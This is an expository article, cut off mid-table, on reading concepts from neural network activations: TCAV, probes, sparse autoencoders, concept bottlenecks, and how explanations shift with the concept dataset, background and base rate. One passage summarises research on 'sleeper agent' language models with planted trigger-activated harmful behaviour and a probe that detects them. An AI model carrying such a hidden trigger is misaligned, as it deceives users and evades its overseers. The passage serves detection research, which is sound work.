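# Explaining Concepts in Neural Network Activations on Real-World Data

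## How concepts are read from activations, and what a controlled benchmark holds fixed

Concept-based explanation describes the inside of a neural network in words that people already use, such as "bed", "striped" or "personal name". It is part of interpretability, the study of how trained AI models arrive at their outputs. A neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list a layer produces is its activation for that input. At each layer, an image network has one activation per picture, and a language model has one per token, the word or piece of a word in which it processes text. Training determines these numbers and nobody assigns them a meaning, so a person learns almost nothing from reading them directly.

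*Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept as a notion that natural language can describe, which is the usual definition in the field. Linking a concept to an activation requires a concept dataset, which consists of labelled examples that define the concept or help to name it. For "bed", these could be photographs with and without beds. Researchers developed most of the methods on tidy datasets of this kind, and they and several companies have since tried them on medical images, customer messages and prompts to AI services. The five methods below all date from before 2025, and today's tools derive from them.

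### Labelling a single neuron

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) labeled single units of image networks. A unit in a convolutional layer produces a coarse map of the picture, with one value for each location. Bau and colleagues compared these maps with Broden, a concept dataset they merged from several older collections. Most objects, parts and materials in Broden are outlined down to the pixel.

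For a unit k, the procedure starts with running every picture through the network and finding the threshold T_k that only the top 0.5 per cent of the unit's values exceed. The next step is to enlarge each map to the size of its picture and mark the pixels where the value reaches T_k. Call the marked region M_k(x), and call the region that carries the label c in the dataset L_c(x). The score of the unit for the concept is the intersection over union, summed over the pictures:

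IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

This score is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one. Bau and colleagues count the unit as a detector for c if the score exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, they keep the one with the highest score.

That threshold is low, since marked and labelled regions of equal total area need to share only about 8 per cent of that area. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but leaves the ranking of networks stable. This supports using the method to compare networks, but gives less reason to rely on any one label. They also asked human raters to judge the labels, showing them 15 highlighted patches for each unit of a scene classifier. In the last convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of labels that people had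 written. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. Both comparisons exclude units that people could not interpret.

The method can only return labels on its list. As Bau and colleagues note, a unit that responds to something absent from Broden scores badly even if its behaviour is clear.

In one experiment, they applied a random rotation to the 256 units of a layer, which mixes the units without losing any information. A network that undoes the rotation at the next step makes the same predictions as before. Yet the number of distinct concepts that individual units detected fell by 80 per cent. A layer can therefore remain just as useful for prediction while its units become harder for people to name.

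### Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

Networks often spread a concept over many units, so Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, looked for directions rather than single units. An analyst gathers pictures that show the concept, such as striped objects, along with random pictures, and records one layer's activation f(x) for each. The analyst then fits a linear classifier, which is a flat boundary, to separate the striped pictures from the random ones. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector v perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side. For some concepts, thirty pictures from a search engine were enough.

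So far the vector only marks where the striped pictures lie. To connect it with an output, Kim and colleagues take the score h_k that the network gives to a class k, such as "zebra", and compute how the score changes when the activation moves a tiny step along v:

S(x) = ∇h_k(f(x)) · v

If S(x) is positive, a small push towards "striped" raises the zebra score for picture x. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of the class's examples for which this holds. Writing X_k for the set of inputs with label k:

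TCAV = |{x in X_k : S(x) > 0}| / |X_k|

A score of 0.9 means that the push raises the zebra score for nine out of ten zebra pictures. Only the direction of each change counts, not its size, so a concept that raises the zebra score very slightly for every zebra picture gets the full score of 1.

Any set of pictures yields a CAV, even a random set. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the vector many times, typically 500, against fresh random pictures and discard the concept unless a t-test rejects an average TCAV score of 0.5. They discarded a "dotted" concept this way, although it had scored high for zebras. The test guards against noise but not against concept photographs that share an unintended feature, because a CAV depends on the photographs that define it. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the people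 in the CEO photographs wore suits.

Crabbé and van der Schaar also point out, in *Concept Activation Regions*, that training a network to separate classes doesn't ensure that a concept lies on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a classifier places tigers, lions, cows and zebras at the corners of a square, with tigers and zebras diagonally opposite. A straight line can separate any one species from the other three, but no straight line can separate the two striped species from the two plain ones. A CAV would therefore miss the concept of stripes, even though the network keeps striped and plain animals apart. Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the flat boundary with a curved one and treat the concept as a region.

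### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations while the network itself stays frozen. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the linear version this form:

ŷ = softmax(W h + b)

Here h is the activation, W and b are weights that the probe learns from labelled examples, and softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. For a yes-or-no concept, this reduces to one direction and a threshold, so a CAV is the direction of a linear probe. Kim and colleagues compute derivatives along that direction, whereas people who train probes look at how often the classifier is right or, if they run it as a detector, at which inputs it flags. On text, every token has its own activation, so they must also decide how to pool the results over a whole message.

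Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, a probe on the raw pixels got the class wrong 99 per cent of the time, while a probe on the last block of layers was wrong 31 per cent of the time. A later layer cannot contain more information about the picture than an earlier one, so the improvement comes from the layers rearranging that information into a form that a linear classifier can pick up.

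A probe's accuracy means little on its own. Alain and Bengio found that, in a network for handwritten digits, random, untrained layers were enough to reduce the probe's error from 8 to 2 per cent.

### Sparse autoencoders, with the names added afterwards

Neuron labelling, CAVs and probes all require someone to choose a concept first, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from activations alone. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set, and people name the directions later. The method assumes that networks represent concepts as directions, and that a layer uses more of these directions than it has dimensions.

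Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time a production language model of the AI company Anthropic. For an activation x, the encoder computes a strength for each unit i, and the decoder adds up the units' directions d_i in proportion to those strengths:

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

x̂ = b_dec + Σ f_i(x) d_i

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves most units off. Training minimises the average of

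‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x) ‖d_i‖

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many or strong units. Each unit is an SAE feature. The largest SAE had about 34 million of them, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Across the three SAEs that the team trained, the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, so up to a third may lie outside the features altogether. In the largest SAE, roughly 65 per cent of the features never came on in a sample of ten million tokens. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, list several successors to this design. One of them, the top-k SAE, drops the penalty and simply keeps the k strongest units.

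An SAE feature initially has a number but no name. Feature 31164353 was named "Golden Gate Bridge" because the passages that activate it most strongly are almost all about the bridge. Language models now often write these descriptions, which is called automatic labelling. Lee and colleagues note that someone also has to name what label-free methods in vision find, so the labelling effort moves to the end of the process.

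Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations for each of four features chosen for their plain meanings. When a feature was strongly active, the text fit its description. They found it much harder to measure whether a feature activates every time its concept is present. This matters for anyone who wants to use a feature as a detector, because reading the passages that activate it won't reveal the ones it misses. Barez and colleagues describe one known cause of such misses, feature absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive because a more specific one has taken over its direction.

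If labels are available, an engineer can also train an SAE probe, which uses the feature strengths instead of the raw activation. Barez and colleagues consider an ordinary linear probe more direct for a concept known in advance, and SAEs better suited to finding out what features exist.

### A network built around its concepts

Concept bottleneck models instead build the concepts into the architecture. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, describe three steps: an encoder computes z = g(x) from the input, a second function turns z into concept values c = h(z), and a simple predictor computes the answer y = f(c). The predictor receives only c. If the model mistakes a living room for a bedroom because its value for "bed" is 0.8, a user can set that value to 0 and get a corrected answer.

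This only works well if c contains everything in the input that matters for the answer. Otherwise accuracy drops, or the concept values carry information that their names do not cover, which is called leakage. Early versions also required a dataset with full concept labels, which people rarely have, as Knab and colleagues note.

### Three claims that one label can support

A researcher who finds a direction in a scene classifier and labels it "bed" might mean that a classifier can decode "bed" from the activations, that the network uses "bed" to reach its answers, or that the label will help a person understand the network better. These claims are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence.

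Decoding needs accuracy on examples that the probe has not seen, together with a baseline. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the options, among them always guessing the commonest label and probing a network with random weights. Another comes from Hewitt and Liang, who trained the same probe on randomised labels and defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

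If a probe scores 95 per cent on the real labels and 90 per cent on the random ones, its accuracy is mostly evidence that it can memorise. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes tend to be selective and more complex ones often are not, where a selective probe is one that scores much higher on real labels than on random ones. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) describes a related problem that neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". A strong enough decoder could recover the objects in a scene from retinal cells, but this would not show that the retina recognises objects.

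Being able to decode a property from a network's activations does not establish that the network uses it. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he, Ravichander and Hovy built training sets where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the trained network.

To show use, a researcher has to intervene. Amnesic probing removes the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction w,

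h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

and runs the rest of the network on h̃. If the results get worse, the removed information contributed to them. If they stay the same, very little follows, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. The removal can also damage neighbouring concepts or leave traces behind. Barez and colleagues put the test into two numbers. Necessity is 1 minus the ratio of performance without the component to normal performance, so a fall from 80 to 60 per cent accuracy gives 0.25. Sufficiency is the ratio of performance with only that component intact to normal performance. They recommend comparing both with random components of the same size.

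The TCAV score is somewhere in between. Unlike a probe's accuracy, it depends on the network's own output. But it only reflects how that output responds to an infinitesimal step along a direction that may encode suits as well as CEOs.

Testing whether an explanation helps people understand a model requires studies with people. Barez and colleagues define the utility of an explanation as the chance that someone predicts the model's behaviour correctly with the explanation, minus the chance without it. Such studies are expensive, and the results can be disappointing. Kim and colleagues showed 50 online workers saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most for an output, and asked them to judge whether a network relied more on a picture or on the caption printed in it. The workers were right 52 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50, and they were very confident about as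 often when wrong as when right. This result counts against saliency maps, but the workers saw no TCAV scores, so it doesn't show whether they would have done better with concepts.

A detector can work while the explanation attached to it is wrong. Barez and colleagues recount a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", language models with a harmful behaviour that only a trigger in the prompt sets off. MacDiarmid and colleagues took the difference between activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. By projecting activations onto that direction, they could detect triggered prompts with an AUC above 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing.) They attributed this to triggered and normal activations lying so far apart that many directions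 separate them. The detector's success is therefore not enough to show that the direction represents the model's knowledge that it is doing something dangerous.

That may be enough for a filter, but a wrong explanation becomes a problem when the data change. A "bed" detector that actually responds to pillows will do well in bedrooms and fail in a furniture warehouse, and users couldn't predict that failure from its label.

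### What a controlled benchmark fixes in advance

A controlled benchmark is a test whose inputs and labels the researchers built or selected, usually with training and test examples from the same source. Kim and colleagues built one from pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They printed a caption in each picture and trained four networks on versions with different shares of wrong captions. Then they removed the captions and measured accuracy again, which would drop if a network had relied on the captions rather than the pictures. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV scores matched this result. For cucumbers, the balance varied with the share of wrong captions, and the TCAV scores varied with it.

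The experimenters could reach this conclusion because they had settled so much beforehand. There were two candidate concepts, picture and caption. The experimenters knew what each caption said because they had printed it, and the training and test pictures came from one source. They also knew, at least approximately, what each network relied on. In other work, Crabbé and van der Schaar also balance the classes, using as many examples with a concept as without it. Newer benchmarks keep much of this setup. Barez and colleagues describe AxBench as testing whether a method can steer a language model towards given concepts, and RAVEL as testing whether it can locate them.

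Controlled benchmarks are still useful, because there is little reason to trust a method on unknown answers if it fails on known ones. In the same paper, Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, where they could compare the results only with a doctor's judgement.

Applying a benchmark result to a different use causes problems. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) distinguishes ordinary classifiers, which have to perform well on both experimental and real-world data, from probes, which measure how easily a property can be decoded. A company that installs a probe as a filter is using it as an ordinary classifier, so it needs to know the false positive rate (the share of concept-free examples that the probe wrongly flags), the false negative rate (the share of examples with the concept that it misses) and the base rate (the share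 of all examples in which the concept is present).

When a concept is rare, most of a probe's flags can be wrong, even if its error rates and AUC are the same as on a balanced benchmark. For example, a probe might have a false positive rate of 1 per cent and a false negative rate of 10 per cent. On a balanced benchmark with 1,000 examples of each kind, it flags 910 examples, 900 of them correctly. In a million messages, of which one in 10,000 contains the concept, it finds 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 9,999 others, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

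### Four questions for a test on realistic data

Lee and colleagues list the cost and availability of concept labels among the field's well-known problems. Crowd workers, medical specialists and language models can all label concepts, but they differ in price and in the errors they make. In the caption experiment, the labels came free with the captions.

A distribution shift between the data that defined the concept and the data in use can come from a new camera, another language, longer texts, or merely a lower base rate.

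Barez and colleagues recommend comparing a method for reading concepts with simpler ones: random directions, principal components (the directions in which activations vary most), single neurons and, where labels exist, supervised probes. For text data, an even simpler method is to read the text. They cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which AI agents with tools for reading activations predicted a model's behavior in altered situations no better than agents with only the transcript.

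Data are seldom entirely real. Genuine customer messages may have labels generated by a language model, and a production system may run on prompts that researchers wrote. The sleeper agents were working language models, but researchers had planted the behaviour that the detector found.

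## A scene classifier explained with two photo collections

A concept-based explanation should describe the network, so it should be much the same whichever photographs an analyst uses to produce it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this by explaining the same scene classifier with two photo collections. To their knowledge, nobody had studied how the choice of photographs, known as the concept dataset, affects the explanation.

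Ramaswamy and colleagues studied a ResNet18, a small standard image classifier, trained on the large Places365 collection to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and corn fields. They used two concept datasets, ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103. Both have labels for objects and their parts, and both belong to Broden, the merged collection that Bau and colleagues used to label units. The photographs are real but all come from research datasets, so the study shows what changes when one benchmark is swapped for another, which is a milder test than switching to pictures from a classifier's users.

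### Two sets of explanations

The simplest of the three methods is a regression that predicts the network's answer from the list of objects in each picture. A penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, and the objects with the largest remaining weights serve as the explanation. For the class "hockey arena", the explanation from ADE20k was grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard, while the one from Pascal was plaything and road. For "corn field", the ADE20k list was field, plant, sky and streetlight, and the Pascal list was tyre, sky, dog, water and signboard. "Bed" came first for bedrooms in both collections, but the next four objects were all different.

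Some of this is unsurprising, because a regression can only give weight to objects that occur in the pictures. Dogs appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal images and in 0.5 per cent of the ADE20k images. But an analyst who had only Pascal could not know that the list lacked a better word than "plaything".

Ramaswamy and colleagues then labelled single neurons using the overlap score of Bau and colleagues. In the last layer before the output, 123 neurons passed the threshold on both collections. In the main text, they count 60 of these as having very different labels; in the appendix, they list 69. Neuron 239 was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal, and neuron 257 changed from "tent" to "bus". The count depends partly on judgement about which labels are similar. They treated "runway" and "airplane" as similar, but the list of 69 includes two neurons that changed from "car"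 to "bus". On either count, about half of the 123 neurons had very different labels on the two collections.

A neuron that responds to both pool tables and horses would also change its label in this way if ADE20k had few horses and Pascal few pool tables. Ramaswamy and colleagues considered this explanation but rejected it, because for 62 of the 69 neurons the label from one collection scored below the 0.04 threshold on the other. But a label can also score low because the concept is rare in that collection. The procedure treats only the top 0.5 per cent of a neuron's values as active, and the overlap score cannot exceed the concept's labelled area divided by the active area. A concept that covers less than about 0.02 per cent of a collection's pixels therefore cannot reach 0.04, however strongly the neuron responds to it. For neuron 239, "pool table" scored 0.0 on Pascal, as expected if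 Pascal contains hardly any pool tables. Some of the 69 neurons may well respond to several things, with each collection revealing only one.

For the third method, concept activation vectors (CAVs), Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted vectors for 32 reasonably common concepts, once on each collection. The vectors classified well, with a mean AUC of 92 per cent on ADE20k and 88 per cent on Pascal. They then compared the two vectors for each concept by their cosine, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The mean of the 32 cosines listed in the appendix is 0.0875, which agrees with the 0.087 in the accompanying table. The main text gives the average as 0.078, which matches the median.

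A cosine of 0.0875 corresponds to an angle of 85 degrees. "Ceiling" had the highest value, 0.267, and three concepts had slightly negative ones. For a rough comparison, the layer has 512 neurons, and the cosines between random directions in 512 dimensions average zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.044. The two vectors for a concept therefore agree only a little more than expected by chance.

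### How two good vectors can be perpendicular

It may seem odd that two vectors can both detect rocks and have nothing to do with each other. An example with two coordinates shows how this happens. In set 1, every picture with the concept has the activation (1, 1) and every picture without it has (0, 0). In set 2, pictures with the concept have (1, 0) and pictures without it have (0, 1). Subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it gives a direction for each set, (1, 1) for set 1 and (1, −1) for set 2. The score of a picture is the product of its activation with the direction:

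| Direction | Set 1, with / without | Set 2, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), from set 1 | 2 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| (1, −1), from set 2 | 0 / 0 | 1 / −1 |
| (1, 0), from both sets together | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |

Each direction separates its own set perfectly but does not separate the other at all, and the cosine between the two directions is 0. In both sets, the first coordinate encodes the concept. The second encodes context, which appears with the concept in set 1 and without it in set 2. Pooling the two sets cancels out the context, and the direction (1, 0) then separates both.

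The photographs are consistent with this explanation. Ramaswamy and colleagues noticed that bedroom images in ADE20k tend to show the whole room, while those in Pascal tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible. A CAV for "bed" could pick up furniture from one collection and sleepers from the other. If so, the cosines are low because the CAVs contain a lot besides the concept, and we can't conclude from them that the network has no stable representation of beds.

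There is also a more harmless explanation. The cosine compares the vectors' weights, not the scores they assign to pictures, so two vectors with a low cosine can still rank pictures similarly. For example, the directions (1, 10) and (1, −10) have a cosine of −0.98, but they rank all pictures in almost the same order if the second coordinate hardly varies between pictures. Running the "rock" vector from ADE20k on the Pascal photographs and checking whether it detects the rocks would show which explanation applies, but Ramaswamy and colleagues report each vector's AUC only on the collection it came from.

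Chance plays a part too, especially for rare concepts. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how far a measured score can stray from its true value. If n images are a random sample and a share ρ of them contains the concept, then with probability 1 − δ the AUC measured for a neuron lies within

r = √( ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) )

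of the AUC on the whole population of images. For dogs and a 95 per cent guarantee, r is about 0.04 on Pascal and about 0.14 on ADE20k, even though ADE20k is nearly twice as large. Yan and colleagues also propose drawing many random resamples of the concept dataset, labelling the neuron on each one, and reporting a set of candidate labels in place of a single one. This deals with bad luck in the sampling. It cannot deal with a switch from ADE20k to Pascal, because their guarantees assume that all images come from one distribution. If a collection has no pool tables, resampling it will not add any.

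### Cutting objects out of their backgrounds

In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) directly measured the effect of one kind of context, the background. They tested seven networks with different designs on 20 concepts from Pascal and 50 from ImageNetS50, a collection of images of everyday objects and animals with outlines. They used Net2Vec, which fits a CAV to individual locations in the picture, so the vector can be used to outline an object as well as detect it. They cut the objects out of the test photographs, pasted them onto scenes of ten types, and recorded how the overlap between the predicted and true outlines changed relative to an arbitrary background.

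For boats, the overlap was 21 per cent higher than usual on open land and 38 per cent lower in engine rooms. For potted plants, it fell by 17 per cent in gardens. These changes don't always mean that the vector relies on the background. Engine rooms lowered the overlap for nearly all concepts, probably because they are full of detail. Gardens contain other plants that the outline leaves out. Schwalbe and colleagues removed backgrounds that seemed to contain the concept, but they acknowledge that this filter makes mistakes.

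They stress the danger that a driving system could miss animals on roads, but their figures give little support to this example. Road backgrounds changed the overlap by less than 3 per cent in either direction for horses, cows, sheep, foxes, elephants and wild boar, in both versions of the method they tested. The effect was much larger for boats and street signs, at around 10 per cent with Net2Vec.

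Changing the training pictures gave a more useful result. When Schwalbe and colleagues fitted the vectors to objects on random backgrounds, the vectors pointed in clearly different directions from the original ones. They did better on pictures with random backgrounds and as well or nearly as well on the untouched photographs. This is what we would expect from the two-coordinate example, because random backgrounds break the link between the concept and its context, just as pooling the two sets did. Using more than one new background per picture did not help further. The method is easy to apply for anyone who already has outlines of the objects, but many concept datasets only record whether an object is present.

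Any weakness that remains after this treatment may come from the network itself. Schwalbe and colleagues did not test whether the backgrounds on which a concept vector works poorly also cause errors in the network's output, and they list this as future work.

### Concepts that are harder to detect than the scene

Even a concept dataset without such accidents may contain concepts that the network does not use. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" suggests that the network first recognises the toilet and then infers the bathroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues reasoned that toilets should then be easier to learn than bathrooms. To test this, they took the last-layer features of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, a general collection of object photographs, and trained a linear classifier on them for each concept. Features from a scene network gave similar results.

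They measured success by average precision, which is the share of correct flags, averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient. Precision depends on the base rate π, so they calculated it for concepts and scenes as if each occurred in one picture out of 365:

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

where t is the share of pictures with the concept that the classifier flags and f is the false positive rate. The median over the Broden concepts was 7.6 per cent, against 37.5 per cent for the scene classes. They repeated the comparison on CUB, a collection of bird photographs, with a base rate of one in 200. There the median was 2.3 per cent for concepts and 65.9 per cent for the bird species.

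These figures look worse than they are, because even a good classifier has low precision at such a low base rate. "Painting", for example, had an average precision of 10.5 per cent, although its CAV had an AUC of about 95 per cent on ADE20k. But the base rate is the same for scenes, so it does not explain the gap between concepts and scenes.

The implications of this gap are less clear. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn, and they advise using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. Their argument is partly convincing for the last step of the network, which is linear. If no linear classifier can find toilets in the last layer's features, the output cannot depend on a clean signal for "toilet" in that layer. But the classifiers were not applied to earlier layers, one of which may have detected the toilet and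 passed on only "bathroom".

A network can also combine many unreliable cues. Suppose it has five units, for the toilet, the shower and three other fittings, and each is active in 60 per cent of bathrooms and 5 per cent of other scenes, independently of the rest. If one picture in 365 shows a bathroom, only about 3 per cent of the pictures that activate a given unit show bathrooms. Among pictures that activate at least four of the five units, about 97 per cent do, and a third of bathrooms activate that many. Real cues are not independent, so the gain would be smaller, but a unit that detects toilets badly can still contribute to a good bathroom detector.

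The bird experiment also counts against the inference. The model that scored 65.9 per cent is a concept bottleneck model, which uses its concept values by design. Either it learned the concepts far better than a linear classifier on ImageNet features could, or poor concept values are good enough to identify birds, or the values carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. In each case, a low score for a concept doesn't show that the network ignores it.

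The comparison is also uneven because the scene scores come from a network trained to recognize those scenes, while the concept classifiers were trained on frozen features, sometimes with only eleven positive examples.

Following the advice to keep only easy concepts would also produce some strange explanations. Ramaswamy and colleagues examined ten random scenes with another method, which breaks each prediction down into concept vectors, and listed the five most important concepts for each. Every list contained at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene, and for bathroom and kitchen all five were harder. For "art gallery", which scored 27.4 per cent, the only easier concept was "binder", at 42.6. Drawing, painting, frame and sculpture were all harder, so the advice would leave only "binder" to explain an art gallery. The learnability scores are a good reason to doubt an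 explanation, but only an intervention can show whether the network relies on a concept.

### How many concepts people can use

Bau and colleagues' method chooses from all 1,197 concepts in Broden. To find out how many concepts a person can handle, Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants saw a photograph and a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked those they could see. The page added up the weights of the ticked concepts for each of four possible scenes, and participants then guessed which one the network had chosen. A comparison group saw ten example pictures for each scene instead of the concepts.

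| Explanation | Median time per picture | Concepts found, of those present | Correct scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

Guessing would give 25 per cent. Longer lists took people more time and led them to overlook more, but did not make their predictions worse. The concepts' lead over the example pictures could easily be due to chance, because the groups with 8 concepts and with examples had 25 members each and results varied widely within each group.

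The study also favoured the concepts. It used only photographs for which the explanation's top-scoring scene matched the network's answer, so anyone who ticked every box correctly would always give the right scene the highest score. The accuracy figures for concepts refer to this top-scoring scene, so they measure how well people spot objects in photographs more than how well they understand a network.

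Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation should have at most 32 concepts. Nobody in the prediction task saw more than 32, so this limit rests mainly on a second task, in which participants chose between explanations that differed in length and accuracy. Given five options, 82 per cent of participants chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6 per cent chose 64. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and Ramaswamy and colleagues expect that a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list in return for accuracy. A maximum of 32 is therefore a reasonable default for laypeople, but not a limit on what people can understand.

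### Letting the estimate admit its uncertainty

An analyst with the wrong photographs would at least benefit from a warning. Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, built a method, U-ACE, that attaches an error to each concept and gives little weight to concepts with large errors. It needs no concept labels. CLIP, a model that places pictures and phrases in a common space, measures how well a picture matches the name of a concept, as the cosine of an angle θ. U-ACE then looks for a direction in the network under study that reproduces CLIP's scores across the dataset, and expresses the quality of the best match as the cosine of an angle α. For each picture, the estimated strength m of the concept and its error s are

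m = cos θ · cos α, s = sin θ · sin α

If the network encodes the concept well, α and the error are both close to 0. As the encoding gets worse, the strength falls and the error grows.

The last step is a regression of the network's class score on these strengths, with a penalty that depends on the errors. In a simplified version that Piratla and colleagues analyse, w is the direction that determines the class, u is the average direction of the concept, σ² is the variance of that direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The importance of the concept is then

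v = (u · w) / (‖u‖² + λσ²)

An ordinary regression has no λσ² term, so it can assign a large importance to a noisy concept by chance. This becomes likely when there are hundreds of concepts.

Piratla and colleagues repeated the comparison of ADE20k and Pascal using a scene classifier of the same type, with 50 scenes and 730 concepts. They ranked the concepts by importance and measured how far each one moved when the collection changed, as a fraction of the whole list. Concepts moved by 0.41 on average with TCAV and by 0.19 with U-ACE, which is still nearly 140 places. Two other methods that use CLIP but do not model the errors scored 0.32 and 0.33, which suggests that the error term accounts for much of U-ACE's improvement.

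A stable explanation can still be wrong, since a method that returned the same list for every network would score a perfect 0. To check accuracy, Piratla and colleagues compared each method with a regression on human concept labels, which they treat as closest to the truth. U-ACE was closer to the regression than the other methods were on both collections. But the regression's own results changed by 0.41 between ADE20k and Pascal, as much as TCAV's, so they can hardly count as the truth about the network.

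Better evidence comes from 40 ImageNet classes for which annotators had noted a misleading accompanying object, such as the door in pictures of doormats. U-ACE ranked that object among the top 50 of 2,020 candidate words for 36 of the classes, compared with 31 and 29 for the other two CLIP methods. Piratla and colleagues give only anecdotal evidence of how many of the remaining words were wrong.

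Piratla and colleagues also tested what happens when a concept is missing from the dataset. A small network learned to separate red and green images from blue and white ones, so red and green mattered equally. When they removed red images from the dataset, most methods assigned a misleading importance to "red", whereas U-ACE's error estimate was so large that the difference between the two colours was not significant. For the hockey arena, a warning like this would be more helpful than "plaything". But U-ACE relies on CLIP, so its scores are poor for specialist terms that CLIP has not learned, and Piratla and colleagues note that their error estimate does not cover this.

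### Whether to match the training data

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using a concept dataset that resembles the network's training data, and they propose a way to measure the resemblance without concept labels. They replace the network's final layer with a new one, train it on the concept dataset to reproduce the network's original predictions, and count how often the old and new predictions agree. For the scene classifier, agreement was 63.7 per cent on Pascal and 75.7 per cent on ADE20k. It was 89.3 per cent for the bird model, whose concept dataset came from the same source as its training data.

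They overstate these figures by calling them a strict upper bound on how much of the model an explanation can cover. The discarded layer used the same features and agrees with itself completely, so a perfect imitation exists, but training the new layer did not find it. A shortage of pictures may be part of the reason, since Pascal has at most 28 per scene on average across the 365 scenes, and ADE20k at most 54. The test therefore does not separate a collection's size from its similarity to the training data, but it is still a quick way to discover that a collection is a poor fit.

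Matching the concept dataset to the training data also doesn't remove context that both share. If the training photographs show boats only on water, a matched concept dataset will too, and its CAV for "boat" will include the water. In the two-coordinate example, a network trained on pictures like set 1 would get the direction (1, 1) from a perfectly matched dataset, and this direction fails on set 2. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation is only valid for images like those in the concept dataset. If so, to explain a network's answers on new photographs, one should match the concept dataset to those photographs. Matching it to the training data instead works only if the new photographs are like the training photographs.

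Ramaswamy and colleagues concede that researchers have to fall back on Broden or CUB because few large datasets have concept labels, and they call for new ones. In the meantime, an analyst with two imperfect collections can fit each CAV on one and test it on the other, which would immediately expose a vector like (1, 1). It may also be enough to label a small sample of the photographs the network will be used on, which almost anyone can do in an afternoon for beds and boats. Kim and colleagues sometimes needed only thirty pictures for a CAV.

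## Medical images, where experts must label the concepts

Labelling concepts in medical images takes expert knowledge, even for a small sample. For example, a dermatologist is needed to judge whether a mole's pigment network, a grid of brown lines, is typical or atypical. Uneven colour and spacing in the network suggest melanoma. Because this labelling takes up specialists' time, collections of medical images with concept labels are small.

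### What expert labels cost

Derm7pt is a standard collection of 1,011 dermoscopic images of skin lesions, which doctors take through a lighted magnifying lens. Its concept labels follow a seven-point checklist for melanoma. Some of these concepts are rare. Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues, in *Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores*, count 96 images with regular streaks and 183 with a blue-whitish veil.

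SkinCon is a larger dataset of 3,886 skin photographs, which dermatologists labelled for 48 concepts such as "ulcer" and "scale" (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2024, *Pre-trained multimodal large language model enhances dermatological diagnosis using SkinGPT-4*). In the main batch of 3,230 photographs, 26 of the 48 concepts occur fewer than 50 times. Patrício, Rio-Torto and colleagues (2025) left these 26 out of their experiments in *CBVLM*.

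The table also lists collections of mammograms, lung CT scans and photographs of the retina. For mammograms and CT scans, it gives the number of examples that *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (Ma and Gilhuijs, 2026) used.

| Collection | Examples with concept labels | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt | 1,011 dermoscopic images | seven-point checklist |
| SkinCon | 3,886 skin photographs | 48 |
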